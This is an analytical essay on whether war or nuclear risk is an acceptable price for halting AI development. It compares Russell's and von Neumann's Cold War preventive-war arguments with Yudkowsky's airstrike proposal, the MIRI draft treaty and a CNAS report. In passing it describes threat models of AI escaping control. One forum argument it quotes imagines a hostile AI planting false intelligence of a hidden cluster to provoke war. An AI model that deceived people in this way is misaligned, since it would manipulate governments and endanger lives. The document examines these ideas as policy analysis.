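# Is war an acceptable price for stopping a dangerous technology? Nuclear precedents and the debate over force against AI development

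## The argument and the terms it uses

Since 1945, some writers and officials have argued that a technology can be dangerous enough to justify war, or at least a risk of nuclear war, to stop it. The first such technology was the atomic bomb. In the late 1940s, while only the United States had one, the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union, and so did the mathematician John von Neumann, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. Today the argument concerns advanced artificial intelligence. Its best-known statement is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 TIME article in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to training large AI systems, enforced by airstrikes as a last resort.

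Both versions of the argument weigh a war now against harm the technology might cause later. Advocates in the 1940s feared a human enemy, the Soviet Union, armed with its own bomb. Many people who worry about AI fear a disaster that no government would have intended.

### Terms from AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, but writers disagree about which humans. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the standard at roughly the median person, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) at a well-educated adult, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) at the most competent humans. A system could meet the lowest standard well before the highest, so people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may simply be using different definitions.

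Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so a program that only beats everyone at chess does not qualify. Rendall and colleagues compare the possible gap between such a system and humans to the gap between humans and frogs, though they still describe superintelligence as a theoretical possibility. The worry about timing is that the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short because of what they and others call an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are better still at building the next ones.

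In US government documents from late 2026, "superintelligence" may refer to an ordinary chatbot. In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order directs federal departments to write "superintelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Some agencies still use the old term.

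An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss covers a future in which people survive but machines, or a single regime that no one can remove, decide everything that matters.

The data centres in dispute are buildings that hold thousands of specialised computer chips. Companies use them to train AI models, which means running the long computation that produces a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty centred on these chips. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They reason that governments can find, count and inspect the chips because they are expensive and specialised, and because training at the frontier takes thousands of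 them. Governments can also bomb the chips for the same reasons. A new algorithm, which may exist only in a few researchers' heads, is much harder to locate or destroy.

### Terms from strategy

Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening consequences that outweigh its benefit. Strategists contrast it with compellence, which means forcing an opponent to change what it is already doing. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, notes that the two overlap, because a threat that makes an enemy halt something already under way could be called either. An ultimatum demanding that a government stop work on a half-built data centre would be an example.

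Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither can gain by starting a nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adapts the idea to AI as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed condition in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects.

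Under MAD, a country that carried out a nuclear threat would itself be destroyed, so an opponent has reason to doubt such threats in smaller disputes. One way round this is brinkmanship, which means deliberately accepting a shared risk of war to make an opponent give way. A government practising it need not threaten to start a war on purpose, because the risk that events might get out of control is enough. UC San Diego's *Brinkmanship*, an outline for a university lecture, discusses it alongside the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Its example of brinkmanship that led to war is the Six-Day War of 1967.

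The same war is RAND's standard example of a preemptive attack, one made in the belief that the enemy is about to attack. Israel struck Egypt, and then Syria, to avert a coordinated assault by its neighbours. A preventive attack, such as Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, is made when no enemy attack is imminent, to stop a threat that may arise later. International law generally accepts preemptive attacks as self-defence and usually rejects preventive ones.

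That legal difference gives governments a motive to call preventive attacks preemptive. RAND observes that the US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for both. The same usage appears in the AI debate. Yudkowsky has written of being willing to "preemptively destroy" a data centre, and the MIRI draft treaty refers to "pre-emptive actions". Under RAND's definitions these would nearly always be preventive attacks, because the imminent event is the completion of a machine, not an attack by its owner. RAND does allow for borderline cases in which a threat is years off but the last good chance to stop it is only weeks off, which is how Israel saw Osirak.

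In one respect, the AI case also fits neither category. RAND's attacker expects armed aggression from an adversary. That matches the fear that a rival will use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. It doesn't match the other fear, that the system will escape everyone's control, because the government building it may have no hostile plans and its own citizens would be among the victims.

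### Five premises

The argument for force needs five premises.

1. The technology could do more harm than war.
2. That harm is likely enough to count.
3. Force would stop the technology, or usefully delay it.
4. No milder means would do.
5. Whoever uses force has the right to.

The MIRI draft treaty contains some version of all five premises. On the first, Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and mass unemployment, but that systems capable of permanently disempowering humanity would plausibly lead to extinction. On the second, they report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and they call a chance of that size unacceptable.

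Their third premise is in Article XII, which permits "Protective Actions": cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military action against AI hardware. How long such action would delay AI development depends on how long development keeps needing large, visible clusters of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a cluster one-ninth the size could do the same job two years later. This is partly why they want to restrict research as well as chips.

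Under the draft, force is a last resort. Except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. This is the fourth premise, but the list omits a milder option, which is for the country building the AI to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure adversaries that it would not "trample" them even if it had the power to. Complete reassurance may be impossible, but the paper suggests that a modest gain in their confidence might be enough to keep them from preventive war. Such reassurance addresses the fear of domination, but a government that feared losing control of the AI itself would have little reason to be comforted by a rival's good intentions.

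Scher and colleagues support the fifth premise, the right to act, by appealing to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and they require that any action be necessary and proportionate. They would allow such action against states that never signed the treaty. Yudkowsky, who proposed the same thing, concedes that it would be "extraordinary".

The first three premises can be put into a rough inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the technology, once built, causes the disaster, *s* the chance that force would prevent this, and *r* the chance that using force leads to nuclear war. Let *E* be the harm of the disaster and *W* the harm of the war. Leaving aside the smaller costs of a conventional strike, force has the better expected result only if

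*p* × *s* × *E* > *r* × *W*.

A very large *E* can make up for a small *p*, so advocates of force can argue from a 10% risk without showing that disaster is certain. If *s* is zero, though, the argument fails however large *E* and *p* are. With the fourth premise, *s* measures only what force achieves beyond the milder means. The fifth premise does not appear in the inequality, so someone could accept every number there and still hold that no state may bomb another on the basis of a forecast.

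According to RAND, the decision to strike first depends on two variables similar to these: how certain the threat is, and how much better off the attacker would be if it struck first. The second includes political damage to the attacker. In October 1973 Israel would have gained a considerable military advantage by attacking Egypt first, but it held back because of the political damage it would have suffered.

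### Four claims that people confuse

Someone who says that stopping a technology is "worth a war" might mean any of the following.

- (a) Governments should accept some risk of nuclear war in enforcing a treaty against it.
- (b) They should be ready to strike a site with conventional weapons even if its owner has nuclear weapons.
- (c) They should use nuclear weapons to stop it.
- (d) A nuclear war would be better than the technology's being built.

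Someone can consistently accept (a) and reject (d). Suppose an official thinks that extinction would be five times as bad as a nuclear war, and that the technology has a 10% chance of causing it. Suppose also that enforcing the treaty would have an even chance of preventing the disaster but would add a 1% risk of nuclear war. If a nuclear war counts as 1 unit of harm, enforcement prevents an expected 0.25 units (10% of 5, halved) and adds an expected 0.01, so the official accepts (a). The official rejects (d) because a certain nuclear war would do 1 unit of harm, while the expected harm from letting the technology be built is only 0.5.

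The factor of five is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If only expected harm matters and the other numbers stay the same, anyone who thinks extinction is more than ten times as bad as nuclear war must also accept (d). People who count the loss of all future generations often think it is that bad.

The other claims are also distinct. Claim (b) implies some version of (a), since bombing a nuclear power's territory almost certainly carries some nuclear risk, but a government could accept (a) and use only blockades or sanctions. Claim (c) does not require (d). Before 1949 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an American nuclear attack, so advocates of such an attack could favour using the bomb without favouring a nuclear exchange. A person might also believe (d) and reject (c), thinking that conventional weapons would be enough or that using nuclear weapons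 first is always wrong.

The response to Yudkowsky's TIME article shows this confusion. He wrote that allied countries should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs, and Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* turned this into claim (d). In a clarification, reproduced in the forum post *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, Yudkowsky affirmed (a) and (b), even where the data centre's owner threatens nuclear retaliation. He rejected (c), writing that the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons still made sense to him. The headline had some basis, though, because the article also ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone, so for him *p* is close to 1, and (d) follows as long as a nuclear war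 would leave survivors.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- |
| 1. More harm than war | Estimates of the deaths and lasting damage from nuclear war and from AI |
| 2. Likely enough to count | Surveys of experts, forecasts, and arguments about how AI could escape control |
| 3. Force would work | Histories of attacks on nuclear programmes, statistics across many such cases, and formal models of deterrence and sabotage |
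| 4. No milder means | The record of arms-control agreements, documents on the options governments weighed, and models of bargaining between rising and declining states |
| 5. A right to use force | Moral philosophy and international law |

War games mainly provide evidence about *r*, the chance that a limited strike grows into a nuclear war, because participants act as leaders who must decide how to respond to such a strike. Public polls, as distinct from expert surveys, can show whether voters would support a strike, which affects whether a government's threat is believable, but they don't show how dangerous the technology is.

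The evidence is also better in the nuclear case than in the AI case. By 1946, anyone weighing the first premise for the atomic bomb could look at what it had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Superintelligence has no such record, so the first two premises rest much more on judgement for AI.

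## What has been said about using force against AI development

### Bostrom on striking first

Two decades before Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that states might have to attack a country to stop it developing a dangerous technology. In his nanotechnology example, a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom. Designs for self-copying devices that could destroy the biosphere may already be on the internet, and there are no reliable defences yet. Bostrom hopes most governments would agree to control the machine, but one might refuse. He thinks other states would then have a duty to strike first, even if that country had attacked nobody. He counts developing such a technology without safeguards as an act of aggression, because it endangers the world more than firing several nuclear missiles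 in random directions would.

Bostrom treats force as a last resort. He argues that the attack should be no larger than the threat requires, and that the attackers might owe compensation to the people of the country they attack, most of whom would bear little blame. He also wants the public to think about such a case in advance, because democracies find it hard to act before a danger has shown itself, and with this danger there might be no chance to act afterwards.

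Bostrom's example is closest to claim (b), that governments should be ready to strike with conventional weapons even if the owner has nuclear ones. But he does not say whether his imaginary country has nuclear weapons. His remark about missiles is about how much danger that country imposes on others, not whether nuclear war would be acceptable. His example also assumes that disaster is nearly certain and that a strike would prevent it, which are the two things people dispute most about AI.

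Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has two relevant passages, and neither recommends an attack. In one, he writes that the United States might have used its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s to threaten a first strike on any Soviet bomb programme and, if necessary, to carry it out. Or it might have bargained for a world authority with sole control of the bomb, which the Baruch Plan of 1946 attempted in a milder form. He thinks it may be a sign of progress that the idea of threatening a nuclear first strike now seems silly or obscene, so the passage does not endorse claim (c), the use of nuclear weapons to stop a technology.

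In the other passage, Bostrom forecasts that a powerful state might try to acquire a foreign AI project through espionage, theft or conquest, and might destroy the project if it failed, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. He therefore expected a host's nuclear weapons to protect its data centres. Yudkowsky later argued that nuclear weapons should not give data centres this protection.

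### The TIME article

On 29 March 2023 Yudkowsky published his TIME article in reply to an open letter that asked laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He thought the letter asked for too little. According to a later TIME profile, he had spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI would probably kill everyone.

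He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armed forces. Governments would close the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI models) and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the cap as algorithms improved.

Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes concerns a country "outside the agreement" that is building a GPU cluster. He argues that governments should fear a breach of the moratorium more than "a shooting conflict between nations", and should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". "Rogue" here describes a data centre in a country that never joined the agreement and so has not broken a promise, though some readers took it to mean one run by a terrorist group or a reckless company. Even a company's data centre stands on some state's territory.

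In the next paragraph, he writes that diplomats should say explicitly that stopping AI from wiping out humanity is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear states would run some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely. The willingness to run that risk is claim (a). Putting extinction above nuclear war is less radical than it sounds, because almost anyone would agree that the death of everyone is worse than a war with survivors. The ranking amounts to claim (d) only because he is nearly certain of disaster.

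The same paragraph calls anyone who talks of arms races a fool. China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, and America's large clusters would close along with everyone else's.

### What Yudkowsky added afterwards

Yudkowsky posted two additions in the following days, partly to answer the charge that he was encouraging violence. In the first, dated 30 March, he argued that every law ultimately rests on force, and that an effective treaty may need sanctions that "starve families" or a war that kills people outright. He said he had named these harms so that opponents could argue the treaty was not worth them. He also wrote that threatening such things, and then not having to do them, is "not very morally distinct" from doing them. By that standard, he can't defend the airstrikes by saying the threat alone would probably be enough.

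In the clarification added on 31 March, Yudkowsky denied having proposed nuclear strikes and explained why governments should announce in advance what they would bomb. He wrote that both world wars began because countries had been unclear about what would make them fight. He gave the example of Russia starting to build a large GPU cluster after Britain, the United States and China have concluded that such clusters could kill everyone. If Russia expects the three to back down and they attack anyway, a war that nobody planned would follow. He thinks this reason for announcing targets would hold even if the three were mistaken about the danger.

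An open announcement would help most if it came before Russia had committed itself. If Russia had already promised a nuclear reply, the two sides would be in a game of chicken, and a clear statement from the allies would not give Russia an easy way out.

The Russian example also goes further than the original article. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had asked governments to accept "some risk" of a nuclear exchange. Here he writes that the three countries would not think it in their interest to let Russia proceed, even if its nuclear retaliation were a "true and certain fact". He does not say how large the retaliation would be, but a strike that is certain to bring it is much closer to claim (d) than to claim (a). The clarification therefore withdraws the idea of nuclear first use but keeps the preference for nuclear war over superintelligence.

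He did not expect any government to adopt the plan. He wrote that it would be impossible if it needed every country's consent, so he wanted a coalition that could act against a country that refused to join. His precedent was Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor. Without the raid, he argued, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait.

### The deleted tweet and the phrase "nuclear war is worth it"

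Someone on Twitter told Yudkowsky that he had "gestured at nuclear risk" and asked how many people were "allowed to die to prevent AGI". He replied that enough people should survive, close enough together, to form "a viable reproductive population", with some to spare and a sustainable food supply. As long as that held, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the tweet because he worried that some people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike, but the text survives in forum discussions of the TIME article, where commenters had copied it.

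The reply is close to the strongest possible form of claim (d). If 10,000 survivors were enough, for instance, it would allow the deaths of more than 99.999% of the world's eight billion people. Its reasoning is that near-extinction is better than extinction because humanity could recover from it. It doesn't address who should start a war or with what weapons.

In one of these forum discussions, a critic accepted that Yudkowsky had not advocated a first strike but thought the tweet showed that he would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI. A defender answered that nuclear powers already accept such a trade, since deterrence depends on promising retaliation that would kill enormous numbers of people. The critic replied that promising something terrible to make a threat believable is different from preferring it, and that the tweet expressed a preference. I would agree with the critic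 on that narrow point, except that, as another commenter observed, any actual decision would weigh a risk of AGI against a risk of nuclear war. The tweet assumes both outcomes are certain, so it doesn't help a government decide how much risk to accept.

The phrase "nuclear war is worth it" is a critic's summary and does not appear in the article, the two additions or the tweet. The closest published wording is the Vice headline, which fairly describes how Yudkowsky ranks the outcomes. The text under the headline is unfair because it says he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology", which is claim (c), and he had not made that claim. The critic's phrase is also unfair to anyone who supports a treaty with some nuclear risk but thinks AI is much less likely to kill everyone than Yudkowsky does.

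### The objection that nuclear brinkmanship would backfire

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who also worried about AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users consider AI an existential risk, made four arguments against threatening data centres in nuclear-armed countries. The post allowed that the threat might make sense for someone as sure of doom as Yudkowsky, but its arguments were meant for people who were less sure.

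The post first reverses the roles, imagining that China's leader, Xi Jinping, decides AI is about to destroy the world. He gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or else China will bomb Silicon Valley's data centres. The post puts the chance that Washington would comply at under 1%. American leaders would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would invite further ultimatums from China and others. They would be more likely to speed up AI research and hide their data centres. When the deadline passed, China could either back down, having made things worse, or attack a nuclear power.

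According to the post, governments that feared AI enough to make such a threat and risk nuclear war would also be willing to spend billions or trillions on AI safety research, and could cut a defiant country off from chips and the internet. In that world the danger from AI would be smaller, so there would be less reason to accept a nuclear risk.

The second-to-last argument is that the policy would be unfair. If Uganda tried to build an AI to cure a disease, foreigners with whom it had signed no agreement would order it to stop and then bomb it. The last argument is that an AI that already wanted to destroy humanity could exploit the policy by spreading false evidence of a hidden computing cluster in Russia, much as false beliefs about Iraqi weapons led to the 2003 invasion.

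The ultimatum example is good evidence about threats but weaker evidence about strikes, because an attack could still destroy the building and might delay the project after a government has refused to comply. The length of the delay would depend on how fast the country could rebuild and how well it could hide the next site. The post offers only a guess that the country would try to rebuild and hide it.

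Most replies were about whether Yudkowsky had proposed anything unusual. Some defenders said he had only described how treaties work, since treaties rest on force. Others answered that most treaties do not rest on force, and that countries usually enforce them through economic sanctions or by ceasing to comply themselves. One defender suggested that a country that openly ignored the Biological Weapons Convention might face military action from its members. But the convention lets members complain to the UN Security Council and does not provide for military action.

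The defenders also cited Israel's bombing of Osirak in 1981 and of a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, neither of which led to a full war. Another commenter pointed out that Israel has nuclear weapons and its targets had none, and that nobody was proposing to bomb Russia over its behaviour. The two raids are therefore poor evidence for claim (b), which is about striking a nuclear power.

On LessWrong, a related forum, someone asked whether supporters would accept the bombing of an American data centre if China and Russia had joined the ban and the United States had refused. Several said yes. One compared the data centre to a secret American laboratory working on a virus with a 100% fatality rate, which other countries would be entitled to attack if diplomacy failed. Another had already said they wanted China to sabotage American AI projects, in the hope that if every country sabotaged the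 others, nobody would finish. These commenters were consistent in applying the rule to their own country, but a government would have to persuade its voters to accept it too.

Another commenter thought the plan made sense if the chance of doom was above 99% but was "absolutely insane" if it was below 20%, which he believed it was. The inequality *p* × *s* × *E* > *r* × *W* shows that he put too much weight on *p*, the chance of doom. Suppose again that extinction is five times as bad as nuclear war, and that force has an even chance of preventing doom. At a 20% chance of doom, force then has the better expected result as long as the risk of nuclear war is below 50%. If force has only a 1% chance of working, that limit drops to 1%, and even a 99% chance of doom would raise it to only about 5%.

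| Chance of doom (*p*) | Chance that force works (*s*) | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war (*r*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 50% | any |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | about 5% |
| 20% | 1% | 1% |

The limit differs by a factor of about five between the two views of doom, but by a factor of fifty between the two views of force. The forum post therefore conceded too much when it said the plan might make sense for someone nearly certain of doom. If the post was right that threats would almost never work, and strikes did no better, near-certainty would not be enough to justify a substantial nuclear risk. This conclusion would not apply to someone who counts extinction as thousands of times worse than nuclear war, since the limit rises in proportion to that ratio.

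### The book and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky restated the policy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. The book covers in more detail than the article how a coalition should treat a country that refuses to stop. They write that the coalition should tell the country that it fears the planned data centre and ask it not to build. The coalition should also offer membership of the treaty on equal terms, and avoid using the dispute to lower the country's international standing. If construction goes ahead, the coalition should destroy the site by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike, even if the country threatens to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is justified because data centres can kill more people than nuclear weapons can.

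The book also makes claims (a) and (b), but not (c), and its stated reason leans towards (d). It adds reassurance. A country that believes its rivals are acting out of fear may be more willing to give way than one that suspects a plot to keep it weak. But it might not believe the reassurance, particularly if members of the coalition had been leading the AI race until shortly before.

The thresholds in both texts are low. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. The MIRI draft treaty sets its threshold at the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were released in 2022. Two standard servers hold 16 H100s and fit in a single rack.

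Governments would rarely have reason to bomb just two servers. The draft also bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and 16 H100s, each performing roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, would need about five years to reach that total. The low threshold of 16 H100s is mainly meant to stop people from assembling a large cluster out of many small ones that no inspector has seen. Inspectors and police could deal with violations in countries that have signed, but elsewhere other governments might have to find equipment that fits in a cupboard. Bombers would become less useful for this as algorithms improve and the limit falls.

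The draft's "Protective Actions" amount to claim (b) in legal language. They also amount to claim (a), because the draft doesn't exempt nuclear powers. The draft is more cautious than the TIME article because it normally requires milder measures first, while the article mentions no steps between intelligence about a cluster and an airstrike.

### Stokes and the strikes on Chinese data centres

In August 2026 the idea of attacking data centres appeared in *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with no connection to MIRI's campaign. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific programme. Without predicting whether AGI will arrive, the report assumes that it exists or is imminent and examines how the United States and China would compete.

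The report makes nine recommendations. The controversial one is that Washington should hold a "scenario exercise" to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Others are to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and to set up diplomatic channels with China and put AGI on the agenda. The executive summary does not mention military strikes.

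According to the *South China Morning Post*, Stokes wrote that the government should consider the feasibility of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures, including strikes on data centres before China had AGI. Officials would have to work out which facilities to attack and with what, and weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event on 3 September, he urged the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify such action.

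The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes the former Obama administration official's warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. But Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The MAIM proposal, which also relies on threats of sabotage, depends on a similar assumption.

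As the story spread, coverage mostly left out the exercise. Wilkins's headline accurately uses the word "consider", but the article opens by joking that Stokes wants to bomb the data centres "to smithereens". Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented the bombing as Stokes's own demand. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, called the strikes a "recommendation" that people had widely criticised as reckless. 中华网's headline, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), means roughly "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres".

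The word "reckless" probably comes from William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight. He told the *South China Morning Post* that it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future. He said any strike would risk a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers. Hartung was objecting to carrying out a preventive attack, which Stokes had not recommended, so his objection applies to the exercise only if planning for an attack makes one more likely.

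An exercise might bring a government closer to being able to strike, because it would identify targets and show officials what information they still needed. It might also persuade the participants that no strike would be worth the risk. Publicity is a separate problem. Within about a week of the report's publication, Chinese readers were being told that an American think tank had proposed bombing them, and a Chinese planner who believed it would have a reason to move or protect the most important sites.

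None of the four claims fits Stokes exactly. Claim (a) doesn't apply because there is no treaty to enforce, and he proposes neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear war. Planning for strikes on China leaves (b) open, whereas Yudkowsky had already answered it.

Yudkowsky and Stokes differ more in their motives than in their methods. Yudkowsky fears extinction and would stop AI development in every country, starting with his own. Stokes is concerned with rivalry and would have the United States keep developing AI while preparing to stop China. His report lists loss of control over AI among five ways AGI could change the balance of power, but the intervention he wants rehearsed is aimed at a Chinese lead.

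That makes the case for force harder to make. The harm to be prevented, *E*, is now a loss of American power rather than the death of everyone, yet the risk of nuclear war is no smaller. The report itself says that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A Chinese strategist could also use the same reasoning. American companies were still months ahead when Stokes published, so if falling behind justifies planning an attack, China was the country with reason to plan one in 2026.

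## Cold War calls for preventive war and for accepting nuclear risk

In the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a few people in America and Britain wanted it to use them against the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before the Soviets could build their own. They set out their proposals, and what they expected to happen otherwise, in letters, speeches and policy papers.

### What Bertrand Russell proposed

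In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) hoped for an international authority with the sole right to make atomic weapons, but he doubted that either the United States or the Soviet Union would agree to one. He thought a less desirable option was for the United States to disarm every country that would not join it in a close military alliance. If this took "one or two wars", he wrote, "they would be brief". He feared that respect for international justice would stop the United States from trying it.

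On 1 September 1945 Bertrand Russell wrote to a friend, Gamel Brenan, that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and "establish[ed] a world empire by means of the atomic bomb". He described this as something "which I should not dream of advocating".

By October he was publicly recommending a conditional version. In the magazine *Cavalcade* he proposed a confederation of nations and wrote that war would be justified if the Soviet Union, after time to reflect, still refused to join. He added that "a casus belli", or occasion for war, "would not be difficult to find". He later gave the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as the reason for his policy, but the article appeared months before the plan.

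He repeated the idea for the next two years, usually with some optimism. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong enough alliance could say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think Russia would give way. If it did not, he thought the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government, provided the war came soon.

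His optimism faded in 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and as the Soviets continued to refuse the Baruch Plan. In May he told Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley, that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He expected such a war to leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", but wrote that "even at such a price" the war would be worthwhile.

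That November, at Westminster School in London, someone asked him about Britain's chances in another war. He said there were three alternatives if Russia's aggressive policy continued: war before Russia had the bomb, a far more destructive war afterwards, or submission. He called submission unthinkable and said the choice between the other two seemed clear. Newspapers reported that he wanted to attack Russia.

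### Whether Russell advocated war

Russell denied it within days, and in 1953 he called the story "a Communist invention". The next year Marseille published the 1948 letter. When a BBC interviewer asked in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, Russell answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." In his autobiography he explained the earlier denials by saying that he had forgotten.

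Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes two meanings of "advocating preventive war". Unconditional advocates say that the West should attack now or soon, while conditional advocates say that it should attack unless the Soviet Union, under threat, accepts international controls. Perkins divides conditional advocates by whether they expect the Soviet Union to agree, because those who do are not recommending a policy they believe will lead to war. By this test, Russell's public position from 1945 to 1947 was conditional and hopeful, while the Marseille letter was conditional and pessimistic. Perkins finds no unconditional call for war anywhere, so he considers the early denials accurate. But he doubts Russell's excuse that he had forgotten, since the 1953 denial refers to an earlier letter in which Russell had admitted to favouring threats.

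Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, had been less forgiving, calling the *Cavalcade* article "a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war". He thought the condition in the ultimatum made almost no difference, because it required the Soviet Union to give up its national sovereignty. Perkins replied that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have stayed socialist.

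Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, goes further than Perkins and denies that Russell publicly advocated preventive war at all. He compares Russell to a police officer who tells a suspect to confess or face a capital charge, wanting a confession rather than an execution. Blitz also says most listeners at Westminster School forgot that Russia might accept controls and so avoid war, which was the outcome Russell most preferred. He attributes the harsh tone of the Marseille letter partly to the Berlin blockade, but the full blockade did not begin until late June, several weeks after Russell wrote the letter.

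The police officer analogy leaves out what happens if the suspect stays silent. Russell addressed this in 1959, when he said that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Anyone who recommends a sincere threat also recommends carrying it out if the other side refuses. Perkins's distinction is real, but it is one of degree. Someone who puts the chance of Soviet agreement at 60% counts as hopeful but still accepts a 40% chance of war. So Russell did advocate preventive war if the Soviet Union refused his terms, though he usually expected it to accept them. Of the four claims set out earlier, his position is closest to (c), the use of nuclear weapons to stop a technology, except that the target could avoid attack by agreeing to terms.

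Russell never answered George Kennan, the most relevant critic of such threats. Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union, warned in 1947 that "tactless and threatening gestures" could leave the Kremlin unable to back down, even if backing down was the sensible choice. Blitz considers Russell's silence on this a weakness in his case.

Carrying out the threat would probably have gone badly too. According to Lackey, the United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and no more than fifty in 1948. In a 1948 practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, no bomber completed its mission as planned. Lackey concludes that a war that year would have massacred Russian civilians while the Red Army occupied Western Europe, and he suspects that the ultimatum alone might have led the Red Army to advance west. The size of the stockpile was secret, and when a member of the Westminster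 audience asked Russell why he expected a quick victory, he said that "some people who knew" had told him so.

### Von Neumann and "why not today"

John von Neumann seems to have offered the Soviet Union no terms for avoiding an attack. His most famous remark is "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He added that if someone suggested five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock.

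The remark comes from *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), an obituary in *Life* magazine. Blair dates it to 1950 but does not say who heard it. Later writers took it from him. Blitz traces it from William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma* back through a biography by Steve Heims to the obituary. *Life* printed the remark after von Neumann's death, when he could no longer object, although American Heritage's short review of Poundstone's book, *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), says the magazine quoted him in 1950. Because one journalist is the only source for the quotation, its exact wording deserves little trust.

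It is easier to believe that von Neumann supported preventive war in general. Blair writes that after the Second World War he urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had any. Like Russell, he thought that the world had become too small for independent nations and that world government was inevitable, but that it could not come while Soviet communism ruled half the globe. In a letter of November 1951 to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, von Neumann wrote that the conflict would very probably end in total war. He concluded there that America should arm as fast as possible, which is not a call to strike first.

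If Blair's date of 1950 is right, the "why not today" remark came after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in August 1949. An attack by then could no longer have kept the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. At best, it could have destroyed a small arsenal before it grew.

### Officials who wanted to strike first

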